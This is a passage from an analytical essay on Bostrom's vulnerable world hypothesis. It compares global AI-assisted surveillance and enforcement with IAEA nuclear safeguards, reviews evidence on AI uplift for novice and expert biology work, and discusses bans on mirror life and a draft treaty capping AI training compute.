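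Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. He doesn't show the calculation. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2% of that year's world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1% only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. The difference hardly matters, because the $140 is a price he imagines technology reaching, not an estimate of the system's cost.

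The price, 38 cents per person per day, also leaves little for staff. Hiring one officer for every hundred people at $14,000 a year would use up all of it. The system is affordable only if the software very rarely refers cases to a human, and how often it does so depends on its error rate.

Bostrom adds that at this price the panopticon would probably save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. A system used only to detect acts of mass destruction would be much less intrusive, but it would not pay for itself because it would not produce those savings.

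Bostrom also mentions less complete versions. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or states might lock up anyone judged, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, states would jail 99 innocent people for every real attacker. Bostrom predicts, probably correctly, that the public would support a policy of this kind after losing a few great cities.

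### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom offers the panopticon as an illustration, though critics often report that he wants it. He explains in a note that he gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of how such a system could be used. He argues that if a technology let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, a general ability to stop them would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

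The powers Bostrom has in mind are also narrow. He wants states to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and global institutions to be able to settle disputes that would otherwise devastate civilisation. The hypothesis gives no reason to make states cooperate on anything else. He suggests starting with partial measures in biology, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories, tracking materials and equipment better, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

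Bostrom does make some radical claims. He writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He also doubts that the world can wait for a clear warning. A blogger might work out how to turn a published result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. States might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to abuse the system. He thinks the risk might be worth taking, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

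The misreading is understandable because the paper's opening summary puts the need for worldwide surveillance under the heading "Policy Implications", and Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance until near the end.

Bostrom's panopticon does not involve a superintelligence. Its AI sorts video, and people decide what to do. Later writers on AI have linked surveillance and superintelligence more closely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI surveillance could help stop bioterrorists and groups plotting coups, but warns that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI protected it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question the minimum intervention in other countries needed to keep the world stable. It cites Bostrom and suggests that a country that had successfully built superintelligent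 AI could leave the question to its systems.

### The dangers of the remedy

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 review of an early version of the paper. He argued that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in strange futures should also look for unfamiliar harms. He also applied the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", since it may be very hard to weigh an extreme but unlikely scenario that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. This criticism is fair. In terms of the break-even test, Bostrom discusses r, the risk without an enforcer, but says little about q, the risk that the enforcer itself causes disaster.

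Defenders of free scientific progress accept Bostrom's urn but argue that faster invention by more people could make the world safer. Suppose the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it, such as an engineered virus and a cheap vaccine. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time, but if they draw both at once, it always comes with its antidote. On this view, a government that slowed research would delay the antidotes as well as the dangers.

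This assumes that every black ball has an antidote, but nobody knows whether that is true. It also treats discovering a protection as equivalent to deploying it. A virus that an attacker releases once, in one place, could spread long before a vaccine reached the billions of people who need it.

The same critics are more persuasive about the state. Governments often have the power to solve a collective problem and choose not to. Most subsidise farming in ways economists have long considered wasteful, because farmers are well organised. A world surveillance state would also need to keep power against everyone who hated living under it. If 15% of the world's population resisted and the state killed them, that would meet Bostrom's own definition of civilisational devastation. One answer is that a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI would not need to kill opponents who could not threaten it.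 That security would remove one motive for mass killing, but also the main reason rulers have had to compromise with the people they rule.

### Finding the black balls and the people who would use them

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment in *Global Policy*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests two additions to Bostrom's proposals, neither of which would need universal surveillance. He thinks the urn makes invention look far too random, because technologies depend on one another in ways that people can chart, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could therefore map the possibilities, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car, which a mechanic can do without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together.

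Some mapping of this sort seems clearly worthwhile, and it is one of the few measures that could help with hidden dangers. But the apocalyptic residual could also use a good map to find black balls. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing true information that helps someone do harm. Even with a map, somebody would still have to stop people from pursuing the technologies it identifies.

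The other proposal is Ćirković's suggestion that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers. He compares this to Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the scientist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavier surveillance could then create more of the people it is meant to catch, which would seem to justify even heavier surveillance.

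A novel is weak evidence for this, although oppression plausibly makes some people want revenge. The vicious circle is also less frightening than it sounds, by Bostrom's own arithmetic. If halving the residual lowers Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more. For the same reason, the deradicalisation that Ćirković recommends would probably achieve little by itself.

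### Do enough people want mass destruction?

Other critics doubt that the residual is large enough to matter. Most terrorists have political aims, so governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and may not be very competent. No terrorist attack has yet killed millions of people, which suggests that such attacks are harder than they look or that few people seriously attempt them.

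Bostrom replies that in a large enough population, somebody will do almost anything. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people worldwide) would use a city-destroying weapon that was easy to make, whatever the punishment. Nobody has measured this fraction, but his estimate does not seem absurd. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

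The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the means to make the weapon. Suppose one person in a million is willing to make it. If only 10,000 specialists can make it, the expected number of willing makers is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance that even one exists. If ten million people can make it, the expected number is ten. This calculation assumes that specialists are as likely as anyone else to be willing, and it ignores the police. Still, it shows why the danger depends so much on whether dangerous skills are spreading.

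### Is destructive capability spreading?

Hanson wrote in 2018 that he had not yet seen a data series showing that the harm small groups can do rises over time. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how deadly weapons are and found no strong trend for small actors. Nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles came out about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

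This counts against the belief that the world is already moving towards easy nukes, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive without any earlier trend. Sandberg's point about support teams also suggests that AI could make attacks easier by doing some of the work for which an attacker now needs skilled colleagues.

The best direct test so far is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Without instruction, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google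 DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

The AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

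This is only partly reassuring. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, too few for the trial to rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. Most of the nine did so without AI, so the tasks were not out of reach for novices even before these models existed. But they had a laboratory and supplies that a lone attacker would first have to obtain.

Smaller and computer-based studies point in the same direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. This would explain why results on a computer look so different from results in the lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI answered biology questions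 about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on some tests. AI seems to have made the knowledge much easier to get, while most of the practical difficulty remains.

Newer models may be closing part of that gap, starting with people who already have some expertise. GovAI's 2026 analysis *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves. This would let more people use specialised tools and let experts test far more designs. RAND, a policy research organisation, also warns that agents may reduce the expertise needed to use these tools.

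In *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic reported a test in which PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for virology and for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully viable. The test was Anthropic's own and measured planning, not laboratory work. Still, the gain for experts was much clearer than that for novices in the 2025 trial.

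Few people have that much training, so helping them is very different from giving ten million people the means to kill billions. The evidence so far fits a growing danger from experts better than it fits easy nukes. A state can monitor a limited number of laboratories and suppliers without monitoring everyone. This could change quickly if robots or better instructions removed the need for practical skill. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with each new generation of models would start the data series Hanson asked for, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

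## What worldwide prevention would require, measured against nuclear inspection

Two existing nuclear monitoring systems give a sense of how much a guardian AI would have to add. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed inspection system in the world. For more than sixty years it has checked that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, and it has legal rights of entry that no inspector of biology or AI has. A separate organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear tests.

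### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that they use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The legal aim of safeguards, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. IAEA (2025) gives a goal of one month for detecting the loss of that much highly enriched uranium, about as long as a state might need to turn it into a weapon.

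Nuclear inspection relies on bookkeeping backed by physical checks. Over any period, a plant's opening stock plus what it received, minus what it shipped, should equal what it has left. If it doesn't, either material is missing or a measurement is wrong. Inspectors also compare buildings with the designs the state has submitted, take samples, and install cameras and seals, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes. The cameras and seals matter because measurements in a large plant are not precise enough. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

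Nuclear inspection is cheap. According to IAEA figures for 2023, the agency had 848 safeguards staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in extra contributions. The staff covered 1,367 sites holding 235,939 "significant quantities" of material, each roughly enough for one bomb. They carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and maintained 1,376 cameras. Only about 275 inspectors regularly go into the field, according to an earlier IAEA publication. The annual cost is about €140,000 per site, or €800 per significant quantity.

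The workload in 2025 was similar, though Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that purchases of satellite images rose to more than 2,800, from 1,768 two years earlier. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes strained budgets and a plan to make the work more efficient by using AI to assist inspectors rather than replace them.

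Nuclear inspection is uneven across states. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards voluntarily, and only on facilities they choose. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them on particular items. According to Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية*, the IAEA reached conclusions about 179 states for 2025, but it could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared. A worldwide enforcer would have to begin with the nuclear-armed states, which now accept the least inspection.

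### What inspectors caught and missed

After the Gulf War in 1991, it emerged that Iraq had been enriching uranium at facilities it had never declared. Inspectors had been visiting the country for years, but they had gone to the declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2023, 142 states had one in force.

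Detection worked in North Korea, where the agency's samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The finding led to a 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years. But the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and has since tested six bombs. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return there "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

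Iran is the most instructive case because the IAEA knew a great deal about its nuclear programme and then lost most of that knowledge. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If enriched further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure.

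The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. A deal in Cairo that September was meant to restore inspections, but Iran ended it in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on its programme. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. The agency has since inspected only the power plant at Bushehr, and it says it cannot give the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium. It has never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, that inspectors were to visit the next day, and that the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

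The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. By then, inspectors had been unable to check the material for about seventeen months, though the agency aims to account for such material within one month.

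This failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The bombing caused only part of it, since Iran had already cut off access to its centrifuge workshops and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) quotes Eslami as saying that every Iranian facility had been under IAEA supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the plant at Isfahan. But his underlying complaint, that inspectors learn where the targets are, is the same one Soviet officials had in 1946. The strikes may have destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also ended the checks that would have shown what survived.

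### Sensors for nuclear explosions

The test-ban network needs much less cooperation. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, told Черненко in the Kommersant interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the finished network will have 337 stations and laboratories, and that over 90% of the system is ready. The stations record vibrations in the ground, very low-pitched sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. Russia hosts 32 of these facilities and still sends in its data, although it revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023. The organisation employs a few hundred people on roughly $130 million a year, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports concern about a frozen budget and unpaid contributions.

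Floyd says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere, and it detected all six North Korean tests. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that states carried out over 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The network probably contributed to this decline, though the end of the Cold War surely contributed more. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, so nobody can yet use it to demand an on-site inspection. Disputes about very small explosions are therefore hard to settle. In late 2025, Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, while both say they observe a moratorium.

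A seismic station also detects a test only after it has happened. This is still useful with nuclear weapons because a test usually comes well before an attack, whereas the first clear signal of a pathogen might be the outbreak. Floyd argues that any state developing a bomb would need to test one, but the United States had never tested the Hiroshima bomb's design in a full explosion before using it.

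### From detection to intervention

To prevent catastrophe everywhere, a superintelligence would have to know what is dangerous, observe it, distinguish it from legitimate work, decide what to do, and intervene in time. Nuclear inspectors do some of this for one technology.

Nuclear inspectors know what to look for because physicists worked out decades ago which materials can sustain a chain reaction and roughly how much a bomb needs. No such list exists for technologies that nobody has invented yet. The enforcer would have to keep discovering new dangers before anyone else did, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international authority do all research on atomic explosives. The enforcer would then know more ways to destroy the world than anyone else.

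Nuclear inspectors now monitor sites using about 1,400 cameras, installed where states have agreed to them, and commercial satellite images. Bostrom's panopticon would require nearly six million tags for each of those cameras. A less intrusive enforcer might monitor only laboratories, data centres and suppliers, but it would still need to see inside them in countries that now refuse entry. Satellite images are a poor substitute for entry. In early 2026 they showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, two of Iran's enrichment sites, but the IAEA could not confirm its nature or purpose without access, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

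Inspectors who have access to uranium can often tell whether it is meant for a weapon, because they can measure how enriched it is. The 2015 agreement with Iran set a limit of 3.67%, a bomb needs about 90%, and 60% is difficult to explain as fuel for a power station. A biologist who makes a virus more transmissible may be trying to predict the next pandemic or to cause one, and the two experiments could look the same on camera. The enforcer would have to infer the biologist's intention from other evidence, or prohibit the experiment whatever the intention.

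Nuclear enforcement decisions are slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 and took another fifteen months to refer it to the Security Council. That delay might be tolerable when a centrifuge plant takes years to build, but not when someone is about to release a pathogen. An enforcer would need authority to act within hours, on evidence that falls short of proof. No international body has that authority over a state's territory, and national police have it only within their own borders.

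The IAEA has no power to intervene. Its mission is to deter, which works on governments that fear the consequences but not on the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Worldwide prevention would need new mechanisms for every step after the report to the board, including any use of force.

### Why uranium is an easy target

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium and plutonium because the materials don't multiply. If a plant has 100 kg and someone takes 25, only 75 are left. Making them usable in a bomb takes mines, enrichment plants or reactors, which are expensive, hard to hide and few enough for the IAEA to list. Both materials are also radioactive, and inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and learn from the particles what a plant has been making. Inspectors can therefore watch several chokepoints that anyone who wants a bomb has to pass through.

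The material accounting used in nuclear inspection doesn't work for living things, because someone can take a few cells from a freezer and grow as many as he likes without the laboratory's records showing any loss. The equipment fits in an ordinary room and has thousands of legitimate uses. Companies that make DNA to order are the nearest thing to a chokepoint, and cryptographic screening may let them check orders without revealing customers' designs. But a benchtop DNA printer would let people make DNA without ordering it from these companies.

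Software is harder to control than nuclear material because it can be copied easily, and copying leaves the original untouched. AI lies somewhere in between. Training a leading model takes a large data centre full of advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so an inspector could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel rods. After training, however, the model is a file that thieves could copy and run on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. Later methods may also train an equally capable model with less hardware. A chip count would therefore give good warning of the next frontier model, but much less warning of a stolen model or one trained on less hardware.

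Even the nuclear chokepoints are getting harder to monitor. The IAEA's methods depend on material staying in a known place or traveling between known places, so the agency is preparing for mobile reactors on ships or in containers.

### How few mistakes it could make

Suppose people make 100 independent attempts at a catastrophe in a century. If an enforcer stops each one with probability p, the chance that none succeeds is p¹⁰⁰.

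| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even at 99.99%, a hundred attempts leave a 1% risk per century, the level at which Ord's imagined world lasts 100 centuries on average.

Each part of the job must be more reliable than the whole. If knowing, observing, distinguishing, deciding and intervening each work 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five work together only about 95% of the time. To reach 99.99% overall, each would have to work about 99.998% of the time.

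These numbers overstate the risk in some ways, since not every successful attack would end civilisation and a visible enforcer would discourage many people from trying. They also understate it, because failures are rarely independent. Someone who finds a way past the system can use it again or tell others, and a single flaw in one worldwide AI could let a whole class of attacks through.

An enforcer could also make the opposite mistake and stop someone innocent. With 8 billion people and a yearly false-alarm rate of one in a million per person, it would wrongly intervene 8,000 times a year, or about 22 times a day. If there were one real attempt a year, matching the hundred a century above, only about one intervention in 8,000 would be justified.

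One false alarm per million people per year is also a far higher standard than it sounds. To meet it, a system that assessed everyone once per waking minute, or about 350,000 times a year, could make only one false alarm in 350 billion judgements. Even an extraordinary rate of one in a billion would lead to nearly 3 million wrongful interventions a year worldwide.

A superintelligence could reduce false alarms by running a quick filter and then looking more carefully at the few cases it flagged. How much this helps depends on whether the second check catches the filter's mistakes. The number of false alarms people would accept also depends on the kind of intervention. Most people could live with 8,000 polite enquiries a year, but not with 8,000 drone strikes. A false alarm about a government could start a war, so even one a century might be too many.

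### What the watching would cost

No government or research group appears to have published a costed plan for using AI to analyze everyone's communications or camera footage, but commercial prices give a rough idea of the cost. In 2025, Google charged about 10 cents for its cheapest Gemini model to read a million tokens, the small units into which AI models divide their input.

Conversation would be very cheap to monitor at ten cents per million tokens. A 2007 study by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues found from recordings that American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. That is about 7.6 million tokens a year, so a model could read a transcript of everything a person said for about 76 cents a year, and everybody's for about $6 billion. This is close to thirty times the IAEA's safeguards budget, but a large state could easily afford it.

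Analyzing video costs much more. Google counted about 300 tokens per second of video in its documentation, so an hour came to about a million. Analyzing sixteen hours a day for a year would cost around $630 per person, or $5 trillion worldwide, more than 4% of the world's annual output. Bostrom's $140 per person was meant to pay for the whole system, including the tags. But prices for a given level of AI ability have been falling fast, and another tenfold drop would bring the cost of analysis well below his figure.

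The $5 trillion estimate leaves out cameras, networks, storage and the police who would respond. It also depends on the price holding at a scale nobody has attempted. Analysing all that video would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ tokens a year, more than 3,000 times the rate Google reported across all its products in October 2025. The estimate is based on a cheap model that can describe what is happening in a room. Recognising an unfamiliar weapon from someone's hand movements might take a far more capable one, and reviewing false alarms would cost extra.

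A state could probably afford to have AI read its citizens' conversations, but preventing catastrophe would cost much more.

### Whose force?

An enforcer could carry out its own decisions with drones and robots, as Goertzel's Nanny would, or it could report its findings to states and leave them to act.

States should usually be able to stop individuals and small groups, because they already have police and few governments want a resident building a pandemic virus. The superintelligence would supply warning and evidence, and national police would make the arrest. Some interventions would not need police, because a supplier could refuse an order or a data centre could cut off an account. This arrangement would be weakest where a state is too disorganised to respond in time or is protecting the group.

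The present system works badly when the offender is a state, because the great powers still have the Security Council veto that Baruch wanted to remove in atomic matters. When the council met on Iran in October 2026, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The force used against Iran has come from two governments acting on their own judgement. A superintelligence would improve the evidence in such cases, but Russia and China could accept that evidence and still vote against enforcement.

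An enforcer with its own forces would avoid this problem and could act faster. To work reliably against a nuclear power, those forces would have to defeat that country's army and disable its missiles before it could launch them, so no combination of states could resist them if the system went wrong. If the enforcer worked through states instead, soldiers and police could refuse its orders, a check that Bostrom's singleton would lack. But a great power could also refuse, so this version couldn't close the gap in global governance by itself.

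The difference between the two also depends on how states arm themselves. If armies and police forces come to rely on AI for their weapons and communications, a superintelligence that ran those systems would in practice have its own force, even if the weapons still formally belonged to states.

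## How much research would have to be stopped

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium and mostly don't restrict research, because knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without the material. If a dangerous technology needed no rare ingredient, an enforcer might have to act earlier and stop the research that leads to it. The amount of useful work lost would vary enormously. A ban on one kind of artificial organism would stop very little useful work in biology, while a detailed plan for preventing superintelligence would end most research into making general AI systems more capable.

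### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. But a laboratory might one day build one, most likely a bacterium.

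In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria leak through the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and the body clears them. But immune systems rely heavily on the shape of a microbe's molecules, so mirror bacteria might multiply in the body unnoticed. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble eating most natural sugars and amino acids, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images.

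The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. This is uncertain, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. But most of the group began as sceptics, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

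Laboratories could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and anyone who had the bacteria could remove it fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat the whole biosphere.

Adamala and colleagues therefore asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop two earlier steps: making a complete mirror genome, and making the full set of mirror proteins a cell would need. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which resist breakdown and may make long-lasting drugs, and most work on synthetic cells that are not mirror cells. Mirror bacteria could help manufacture those drugs, but there are other ways to make the drugs.

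For now there is plenty of room to draw such a line. In 2024 chemists could make mirror DNA or RNA strands of about a thousand units, while the smallest genome that supports a free-living bacterium in the laboratory has about 531,000. The line will be harder to draw as the strands get longer. Two signatories of the warning, writing in Think Global Health, concede that it is unclear what the rules on mirror genomes and proteins should be or how anyone would enforce them.

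Ordinary synthetic-cell research is a bigger problem. Once someone can assemble a normal bacterium from non-living parts, the same procedure with mirror parts should produce a mirror bacterium. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell announced in July 2026 that can feed, grow and replicate, and suggests that mirror life may arrive sooner than people expected in 2024. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still puts it 10 to 30 years away. Either way, the narrow ban allows useful research that will make the ban easier to break.

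The warning against mirror life has been unusually successful. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be working on mirror organisms, though the EU, the United States and China all funded such projects in the past. Nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Germany's biosafety committee independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's main research funder, however, has only added the topic to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

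The firmest rule so far is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work would need further legislation. In most cases it also does not restrict purely computational research, even when that research designs new organisms. No government had banned mirror life by law as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The halt therefore depends mostly on continued agreement among scientists.

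### Secret inventions and restricted data

The United States has tried to suppress knowledge by law for more than seventy years. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the idea if a government agency decides publication would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it risks up to two years in prison.

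The patent office had 5,135 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2010 and 6,057 at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to figures it released to the Federation of American Scientists. The total rose by about 77 a year, and the office receives more than half a million applications annually. So a state can keep thousands of inventions unpublished for a long time while leaving nearly all inventors alone. The counts don't show how many of these inventions were dangerous or how many someone else discovered independently.

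The rule for nuclear knowledge is broader. Since 1946, US law has treated information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel as "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the law makes no exception for someone who works it out alone from public sources. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional.

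Secrecy has been much worse at preventing rediscovery. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. British government mathematicians invented a form of public-key cryptography in 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the same method by 1977.

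A few years can matter a great deal in a war, but existential security has to last. Secrecy can also make rivals suspect the worst. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" for mirror life because the materials and skills are available worldwide. They want the United States to commit openly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is.

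### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), spells out the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every country, and the halt might last for decades.

The agreement measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform, and prohibits any run above 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The limit would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the maximum. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.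 They chose a low limit because one set too high could be fatal.

Intelligence agencies and police would find the world's existing AI chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their top speed in a standard training format, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²². The limit would therefore be effective against prohibited training but would do little to prevent unapproved training of medium size.

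Limits on computing power would not last by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, a fixed limit would allow more and more capable systems:

| Years of progress at this rate | A 10²⁴ run would match a run today of | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Unmonitored H100s needed to hold it constant |
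|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 |

After about two and a half years, the authorities would have to monitor even individual chips, and after ten years, home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of gains by itself.

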